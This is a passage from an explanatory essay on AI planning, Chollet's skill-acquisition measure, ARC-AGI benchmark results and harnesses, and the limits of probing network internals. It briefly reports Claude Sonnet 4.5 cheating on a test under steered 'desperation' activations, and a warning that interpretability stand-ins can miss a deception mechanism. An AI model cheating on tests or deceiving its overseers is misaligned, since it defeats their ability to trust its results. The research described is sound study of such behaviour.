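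Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight discs, so the length of the answers was not the only problem. But when they restricted River Crossing to solvable cases, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

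The River Crossing result is more informative about planning. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, but one simple rule covers all of them. A boat for three can't carry two pairs at once, so the solver has to think ahead about who to leave on each bank. The model did worse on the short puzzles that need this kind of search than on the 197-crossing puzzle.

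The Tower of Hanoi doesn't need search either. One can solve it at any size by moving the smallest disc every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only other legal move in between. The Apple experiment therefore mainly tested whether a model could follow a routine for hundreds of steps without losing its place. (The researchers didn't test people, most of whom would probably slip somewhere in 1,023 moves.)

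*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a perfect solution for 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers split the work into single steps and, for each one, gave a language model only the overall strategy and the current position. This result shows that a suitable harness can make execution extremely reliable, but the researchers supplied the strategy. *LEAD* (2026) uses a more informative test. It gives a model the strategy and requires it to write down both its moves and the resulting positions, so researchers can tell whether it chose a wrong move or lost track of the discs.

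*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) points out that a model might also solve a puzzle of a common size by recalling a memorised list of moves rather than working them out. The study therefore had models make one move at a time in a simulated puzzle and see the result before choosing the next.

### Plans inside networks

Researchers have also looked for plans directly in networks' activations, with the same two methods as in the Othello experiments.

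In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, answered a question by recall or by simple reasoning. The model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised a direct link between the two cities, but the researchers found that it had represented "Texas" as an intermediate step. When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found signs of a direct link, so the model was using both methods at once.

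In another experiment, on rhyme, the researchers had guessed that the model wrote poetry word by word without much forethought. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead.

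They also inserted their own words at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended the next line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In one poem about moonlight, inserting "rabbit" changed the second line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", so the model had clearly planned the last word and written the line to lead to it.

This is planning in a fairly weak sense. The model represented at least two candidate words, but the experiment doesn't show that it worked out a line for each before choosing. It may have just learned to pick the rhyme first, which is a good rule of thumb for writing couplets. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some cases.

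Chess provides stronger evidence of looking ahead. The program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. It used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't, because simple rules of thumb are less likely to be enough for these.

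In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations for one square of the board with activations from a slightly different position. When they did this to the square where the player's second move would land, the network became much less confident in the correct first move. The average effect in one layer was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the unrelated squares, the equivalent fall was from 50% to 37%. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

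So the network uses information about a later move to choose its first one. Search also requires comparing alternatives, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines of play and processes positions up to seven moves ahead.

Even then, looking ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which the same network had the right answer in an intermediate layer and then dropped it. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally, but the last layers favoured safer moves. Counteracting this preference let the network solve 71.7% of the puzzles. One network can therefore contain both something like search and a set of rules of thumb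 that can override it.

The most complete evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the game. Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

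The researchers trained probes to read from the network's internal activations whether it planned to push a box off each square, and in which direction. Together, the probes' outputs formed paths from boxes to targets. The network extended several of these paths at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, it began planning an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Changing the internal plan changed the network's actions. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computing time.

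Evidence for the second condition, evaluation, is the hardest to get, because a network might revise a path without predicting anything. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. Some of the network's weights encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a predictive model of the game. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps so that another path can take over, much as in a backtracking search.

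### Planning like a human

The Sokoban network plans, but it can only push boxes. Classical planners also plan, and on puzzles like those in PlanBench they are faster and more reliable than people. A definition of AGI that only requires a system to plan would therefore include both. Requiring a system to plan like a human would be stricter, but it is less clear what that includes.

Part of planning is deciding what the problem is. Corrêa and colleagues gave both the planners and the language models a complete list of the possible actions and their effects. Someone moving house has no such list and has to realise that the sofa may not fit through the door, that a friend has a van, and that she can ignore the colour of the curtains.

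People also change their plans when something goes wrong. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) suggests testing this by introducing different kinds of errors into the results an AI system gets from its tools. A system that keeps repeating a failed action is probably not working from a model of the situation, while one that identifies the kind of error and changes its strategy may be. The paper also proposes testing whether a system monitors its own progress, for example by giving it unsolvable tasks. o1-preview did badly on such a test when it wrote plans for impossible block puzzles.

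*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute before it pushed a box. This looks like taking time to think. The behaviour is useful, and training had rewarded it, but it doesn't show that the network can detect when a plan is failing.

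A system can plan like a human without searching all the time. Most people faced with 477 blocks would also clear them onto the table first, so Gemini's use of that rule doesn't count against it. But a person would normally notice when the rule stopped working. If there were room for only three stacks, she would think to look for another block to put C on, without needing hundreds of practice puzzles.

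## Intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed a measure of intelligence centered on how much practice a system needs. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task, as the programmers of chess engines did, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data.

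One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It practised by playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of games against itself. A professional player might have 10,000 or 20,000 hours of practice, which is a year or two of continuous play. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in 2019, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, some players found strategies within days that beat it reliably.

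Chollet concluded that intelligence should be measured as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is what a system learns to do divided by what it had to be given.

### The formula

In slightly simplified notation, Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as

I = average over tasks of [ w · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ], where the sum runs over curricula C.

Most of the terms compare the lengths of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that performs a task at the required level, and let H(S) be its length in bits. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X as input, so it measures how much of the solution is missing from X.

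- θ is the level of skill required on the task, and w is the value people place on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, one possible course of practice that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty, H(S | S′) / H(S), where S′ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice cases. GD is 0 if S′ already contains everything the task requires, and 1 if S′ is no help at all.
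- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts practising: (H(S) − H(S | system at the start)) / H(S).
- E stands for experience, the share of the solution that practice supplies. Each piece of practice counts for as much of the missing solution as it contains, whether or not the system takes it in.

Suppose S is 1,000 bits long and GD is 0.8, so the best program for the practice cases leaves out 800 bits of S. For simplicity, let w and θ be 1 and allow only one curriculum. Two systems reach the same skill level. The first starts with 300 bits of the solution and gets another 100 from practice, so P + E = 0.4 and it scores 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. The second starts with 500 bits and gets 300 from practice, so P + E = 0.8 and it scores 1. A program with the whole solution built in would have P = 1 and E = 0, and would score 0.8. That is the lowest of the three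 scores, but it may still be too high for a program that has learned nothing.

The definition of E has two useful consequences. Practice that is irrelevant to the task does not count against the system. If the system forgets what it has learned and has to be given the same information again, that information counts again.

### Why nobody can compute it

Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest program that produces a given result. If someone writes a 1,000-bit program for a task, the solution needs at most 1,000 bits, but a shorter program might exist. For most human skills, such as comforting a friend, nobody can write a program at all. The values w are also a matter of judgement.

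The priors, P, are hard to measure for large language models. Before a test begins, a model has already been trained on trillions of words of text and then extensively on problems, and the developers of the leading models don't publish all of this material. P may be small for a puzzle unlike anything in the training data, or close to 1 if the model has practised on thousands of similar puzzles, but the model could give the same answer in both cases.

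Counting the training as experience instead would not remove the unknown amount, because the formula adds P and E together. A similar question arises about people, since an adult attempting a puzzle has had decades of practice with objects and shapes. But researchers know roughly what every adult has experienced, and they know much less about what a particular model has experienced.

Applying Chollet's definition requires knowing how much of the solution was already inside the system at the start. He tried to avoid this requirement by designing a test on which prior knowledge would help as little as possible.

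### Puzzles that should be new to everyone

Each puzzle in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, so memorising answers shouldn't help. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the puzzles assume only "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects hold together and some basic geometry. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and an annual contest.

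The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried many combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did far worse. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), pointed out that they had taken four years to get from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles.

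ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but harder rules. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the top contest score that year was 24%, from a system that cost $0.20 per puzzle. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Contest entries run without internet access, so they can't use the large commercial models, the best of which now score slightly higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

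The foundation itself doubts that such scores reflect only the ability to learn new rules. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC format, solve them and check the solutions, then train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this until the model has practised on millions of puzzles. Few test puzzles are then really new to the model, even if it has never seen any of them. The technical paper suggests that this has happened, by accident or on purpose. It cites a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC puzzles use those numbers for those colours, but the foundation's prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark.

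That is good evidence that the model had trained on some ARC material. It doesn't show how much the training raised the score, which Chollet's P would have to capture.

Faisal reports that a much smaller system from the 2026 contest, a network with 76 million weights trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It began without the general knowledge that a large language model picks up from text, so its priors were presumably much smaller. To compare its efficiency with GPT-6.2's, we would still need to know how many practice puzzles each had seen.

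### Right answers from unintended rules

A system can also solve a puzzle without finding the rule its author intended. Claas Beger and colleagues tested for this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles in the ARC format, each built around a basic concept such as inside and outside. They asked several models, including o3, for both the rule and the finished grid, then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fit the examples, or wrong.

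When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy. But their rules captured the intended concept much less often than people's rules did, and many relied on surface patterns. Such patterns are easy to find in text because each colour is written as a number. Suppose a puzzle requires picking out the innermost shape, and in every example that shape has the highest colour number. A model could pick the highest number and be right every time, although no person looking at the coloured grids would think of it.

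With images, accuracy dropped sharply, but the models still often produced the intended rule and then failed to apply it correctly. A researcher who judged the models only by their finished grids would have overestimated their grasp of the concepts in the first case and underestimated it in the second.

The written rules are not direct evidence about internals, since a model, like a person, may produce an answer one way and describe it another. The models also date from 2025, so the proportions may have changed a good deal. The test still has a weakness, because a handful of examples usually fits more than one rule and a single new grid may not separate them. A longer series of related problems would separate them better, since a rule about colour numbers would eventually give the wrong answer.

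### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and clicking on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player had to learn in earlier ones.

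There are 135 games, of which 110 are private. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and they tried to make the games unlike existing ones and one another. They checked for novelty by asking whether one program could solve two games in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar. They also required that random play almost never complete a level beyond the first.

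The score depends on the number of actions. If *h* is the number a typical successful person needs for a level and *a* is the number the AI system takes, the system gets roughly

(h / a)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above 100%. A system that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels have more weight, so that in a game with five levels the last accounts for a third of the score. Thinking is free, because only actions that affect the game count.

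This makes the action count a rough substitute for E in Chollet's formula, because a system that quickly works out the rules will use fewer actions than one that tries everything.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts humans at 100% because each game had people who finished it, not because a typical person finishes them all. The foundation paid members of the public to play games they had never seen, about ten people per game, and kept a game if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the 25 public games. All ten people who played one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. Across all 25, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

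The number *h* for each level comes only from people who completed that level. It was originally the second-best player's count, which made the score sensitive to lucky guesses. In April 2026, the foundation changed it to the median. A score of 100% therefore means playing every level of every game about as efficiently as the median *successful* player. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

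### From 0.26% to 100% in eight months

The leading AI systems scored 0.26% at the March launch. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. The release of GPT-6 Astra in September prompted the announcements that AGI had arrived. The foundation tested the model with two harnesses, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

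| System | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the easier public games only |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 contest on December 4. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that ran offline. According to Faisal, the best model on the standard harness by then was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 81.2%.

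With the second harness and its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected that AI systems able to complete the games would still use more actions than people, because it assumed they would need to explore much more. It now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

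### What the harness changes

With the standard harness, a model receives the current state of the game and a record of earlier moves, and replies with an action. It can write notes in its reply, which are included in its input on later turns. But the harness discards the private reasoning that precedes each reply, and once the record passes 175,000 characters, it drops the oldest part.

These details came out in July, when OpenAI's staff investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a model that had to work out the game afresh at every move, without access to its earlier plans. The staff kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarized old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score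 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

The foundation later adopted a harness of this kind, which it calls the provider adapter, alongside its own. The choice of harness made a large difference for Astra, which scored 96.7% on the provider adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% on the standard harness with maximum effort. Astra was also cheaper to run on the provider adapter because it did not have to keep redoing the same work.

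In the standard results, Astra oddly scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. This is possibly because a model with private reasoning switched off reasons more in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. Low effort would then have hurt the score by moving useful reasoning out of the reply and into the private reasoning, which the harness deletes.

Many reports of Astra's success compare its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. But its headline overstates the harness's role, because OpenAI's score on the standard harness alone rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which a change of harness can't explain.

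It is harder to say which result better reflects the model's ability to learn. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied to OpenAI in July that a standard setup without special settings keeps comparisons between companies fair. It also expects a real AGI to cope with the standard harness, since everything needed to win is available and the model only has to decide what to write down.

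Early tests gave good reason to distrust harnesses in general. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one public game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built using a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness contained human ideas about how to play, which helped only in games they fit.

The provider adapter gives the model back its own earlier thoughts and adds no ideas about how to play. OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products. The human testers kept their memories from one move to the next, so the adapter seems the fairer test for comparing the model with people. The standard harness is closer to a test of how well someone with severe amnesia can manage with a notebook, which is a real but different skill.

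The episode also shows the risk of inferring internal faults from bad results. Earlier in 2026, the foundation studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and attributed the failures to three patterns of faulty reasoning (The Decoder, *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*). OpenAI's staff saw similar confusion in the next model and traced much of it to missing memories. The patterns of faulty reasoning may well have been real, but missing memories could have produced the same moves.

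### What the action count leaves out

Even on the fairer harness, a model can beat people on actions and still score lower on Chollet's measure. Suppose a person starts a game with P = 0.3 and needs E = 0.3, while a model starts with P = 0.6 and needs E = 0.15. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both, the person scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 and the model scores 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. The model needed half the experience but was the less efficient learner because it started with more prior knowledge.

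Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra is like the model in this example. Twenty-five of the games have been public since March, and the method for mass-producing ARC puzzles would also work for games. The foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, with little overlap in their rules, which limits how much practice on similar games could help. Such practice could explain some of a result this good on 55 unfamiliar games, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

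The count also leaves out computation. A system can consider thousands of possible moves between two actions without affecting its score. Astra's 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it played each of the 55 games once, whereas the foundation paid people about $13 per game. Chollet's formula doesn't include computation either, since P and E measure only information.

### Astra's written models of the games

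The notes Astra carried forward are unusually direct evidence of how it played. It developed a compact code for each game. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and which way the player is facing. Another matches each operation in the game to the place on the screen where the player clicks to perform it. A third, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a three-step plan for two movable parts of a machine.

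These notes cover the current state of the board, what each action does, and a sequence of actions chosen for its result. In the Othello network, researchers found mostly the first of these. In Pearl's terms, the notes describe interventions. Because the games involve no chance, someone who knows the rules and the starting position can also answer counterfactual questions by working out what would have happened after a different move. This wasn't possible in the drug trial, where two explanations predicted the same result for every experiment.

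A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes, added one for the rules of combat and another for guards on patrol, and wrote a fourth that compared its predictions with what happened. This is a very clear case of building a predictive model, testing it and planning with it. Finding it required no probes, but it is evidence about Astra together with its tools, and the human players had no tools.

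The foundation gives striking examples of the notes but doesn't report how often they were right or whether Astra depended on them. Researchers could test whether it did by editing a note between two moves, much as they edited the Othello network's board. If they changed the recorded position of a control and Astra then clicked in the wrong place, that would show it was using the note to play.

### Clearing the bar without being AGI

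ARC-AGI-3 tested whether AI systems could "efficiently synthesize causal world models" and reach goals without instructions. The foundation says "Astra clears this bar" but declines to call it AGI.

The reason is that the foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games are a small sample of those skills. They are also unusually well defined, with fixed rules, no element of chance and a definite end to each level. Someone learning to teach a class or run a shop has none of these advantages. The foundation had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

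This is consistent, since a system that learns *every* skill as efficiently as people do must be able to learn these games, while a system that learns these games may fail elsewhere. The test can therefore only provide evidence that a system is not AGI. In April, when the gap was still wide, the foundation called its data on human players the "receipt" for the claim that AGI did not yet exist. Five months later the gap on this test had closed, so the claim needed other support.

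The foundation's technical paper also argued that AI reasoning remains tied to knowledge of a subject in a way that human reasoning is not. Astra's results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of this claim, at least for small games with fixed rules. The games don't test another of the paper's claims, that machines were still far from adapting efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation". ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will come closer to doing so by testing the ability to create new ideas rather than apply known ones.

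### Learning that lasts

All the learning in these tests takes place within a single game. For example, Simon Frieder's contest system, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and small reusable programs to files, which remain available when the conversation grows too long for the model to read at once. The model's weights do not change in response to the test games. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, so a system can learn a good deal this way.

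Lasting learning means that a system retains what it learns from experience and can use and build on it in later sessions without being given the material again. This greatly affects how useful the system is at work. A language model that can use a new software library only with the documentation in front of it has not learned the library in this lasting way, as a programmer can.

Changing a network's weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting learning. Many of the best contest systems of 2024 and 2025 used "test-time training", which slightly changes the network's weights in response to the examples in the test puzzles. If the developer restores the old weights afterwards, those changes are lost. A system could also store what it has learned in files and keep them for years without any change to its weights.

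It is less clear whether such files amount to learning "like we do". They suit facts and procedures that one can write down, but written advice is not enough to teach many human skills, such as riding a bicycle. As the notes accumulate, the system must also search them and recognise which old note bears on a new problem. On the other hand, people rely on notebooks and manuals too, and the programs that Frieder's system saves for reuse are closer to a skill than to a list of facts.

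ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether a system retains what it learns, because it measures only first encounters. People had one attempt at each game, and nobody tested later what they remembered. To test lasting learning, researchers would teach a system something new, end the session, and test it on the same material after it had learned many other things. They would also need to check its older skills, since training a network on new material can damage them.

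Under Chollet's formula, forgetting can greatly lower a system's score. Suppose the first system from the earlier example, with P = 0.3 and E = 0.1, now works on the task over ten sessions and forgets everything between them. Someone has to supply the same 100 bits ten times, so E rises to 1 and the score falls from 2 to 0.8 / 1.3, or about 0.6. The system could recover most of the loss by writing itself a file and reading it at the start of each session, as long as the file counts as part of the system and not as outside help.

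## Why facts about internals are hard to turn into a criterion

To use understanding, planning or learning as a criterion for AGI, someone has to operationalise it by turning it into a procedure whose result competent people would agree on. Nobody has done this for definitions based on internals, which AI Snake Oil attributes to "the difficulty of observing and characterizing AI internals". That phrase covers several difficulties, some much easier to solve than others.

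Suppose a company says its new model is AGI because it understands the world causally, as people do. To confirm this, researchers with access to the weights would first have to show that some of the model's activations represent facts about the world and that the model uses them. Then they would have to work out what procedure the model follows, argue that following it counts as understanding, and argue that people understand things in the same way. Any of these four steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

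### From activations to a representation

A probe is a model trained on examples to predict a fact from a network's activations. If its accuracy is high, the network may represent that fact, or the probe may have learned to compute it from other information in the activations.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check whether a probe finds information in a model's activations or learns the task itself. Their probes used the activations of the language model ELMo to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They compared this with a "control task", in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the 45 labels and kept it in every sentence. "Dog", for instance, might always be an adverb. Because these labels were random, ELMo's activations would not be expected to encode them, so a probe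 could get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was slightly more accurate than the others, but it could learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with randomly assigned labels. Measuring selectivity can also change which part of a network looks most interesting. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

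*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this one. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. A probe that is bad at memorising might still be doing much of the grammatical analysis itself.

Researchers now design controls around the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the model was. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among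 activations from the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. The Othello researchers changed the activations to test whether their network used the information, and the same method works on much larger models. In an experiment described in Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to cheat on a test when researchers strengthened the activations associated with desperation.

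Interventions can mislead too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, mention a dispute over whether interventions sometimes activate "dormant pathways", parts of the network that play no role in its normal operation. If so, the output would change as predicted even though the network usually produces it in another way. Still, this step is fairly reliable, because researchers know the main ways it goes wrong and can test for them.

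### From a representation to one algorithm

A tiny network with two hidden units is meant to light a lamp if exactly one of two switches is on (the xor of the switches). The lamp lights if the network's output is above 0.5.

| Switches on | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output: 3 × unit 1 − 4 × unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Perhaps the network computes whether at least one switch is on and whether both are on, and lights the lamp when the first is true and the second is false. Unit 1 could represent "at least one", because it is above 0 in exactly those cases, and unit 2 could represent "both", because it is above 1 only then. But the activations fit the reverse assignment just as well, because unit 2 is also above 0 whenever at least one switch is on, and unit 1 is above 1 only when both are.

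An intervention can decide between these two assignments. Suppose we leave both switches off and set unit 2 to 0.5. If unit 2 represented "at least one", the lamp should light. But the output is 3 × 0 − 4 × 0.5 = −2, so the lamp stays dark, as the original assignment predicts. That assignment predicts correctly for every combination of the values in the table.

However, a different algorithm also passes its tests. Perhaps the network counts the switches that are on, stores the total in the two units together, and lights the lamp if the total is one. Copying both activations from a run with one switch on into a run with none lights the lamp, as this algorithm predicts. The two algorithms extend differently to new cases, so the second isn't just a coarser description of the same process. If there were three switches and two were on, the lamp would light under the rule "at least one but not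 all" but not under "exactly one". Someone asking what the network has understood about the lamp presumably wants to know which rule it has learned, and the network's internals don't settle that.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the same task and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 sub-networks that each reproduced the whole network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per sub-network. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to match them to the network's activations. They found that 159 matches passed every intervention test, including matches for both algorithms.

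The median number of interpretations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is for a definition of AGI. Many of the explanations differ only in which units carry out an algorithm, and that doesn't matter for the definition. The networks are also tiny, although Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid sub-networks in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. A language model uses the same weights for a vast number of tasks, which may reduce the number further, but nobody can count the explanations to check.

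The number of explanations that fit a network also depends on how freely researchers may translate its activations into the steps of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The proof relies on some conditions that the paper argues are realistic, such as that different inputs always produce different activations.

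The lamp network can illustrate why. A slight change to its weights can make the four possible switch settings produce four different pairs of activations. A translation could then be a table that matches each pair to the value that any chosen algorithm has at that point. When a researcher changes the value, the table supplies activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The match comes from the table, as the answers do in Block's lookup machine, so even a perfect match is no evidence about the network.

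Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences that a model has to complete with the right name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right name is "Juana". The algorithm they tested starts by working out the order in which the names appear. With a complicated enough translation, it matched language models with random weights 100% of the time, although such models can't do the task at all. A linear translation came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model.

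This suggests allowing only simple translations, and most researchers do use linear ones. But there is good evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, and researchers would miss it under a strict limit. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Their theorem proves only that a suitable translation exists, not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

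Research on how language models add numbers raises similar questions about real models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which includes the "rabbit" experiment, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* instead reports that three mid-sized models place numbers on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase, and add them by manipulating it.

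The models may add in different ways, or the two studies may be describing much the same mechanism. A point on a helix has both a height and an angle. The height could encode a number's rough size, and an angle that repeats every ten numbers could encode its last digit.

Researchers often study a large model through a simpler stand-in network that imitates it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that the stand-in may produce the same outputs by different means. For example, the original could have a mechanism for deception that the stand-in lacks. Many current models also send each input through only a few of their component networks, known as "experts". Changing an activation can change which experts the model uses later, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in the output.

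### From an algorithm to understanding

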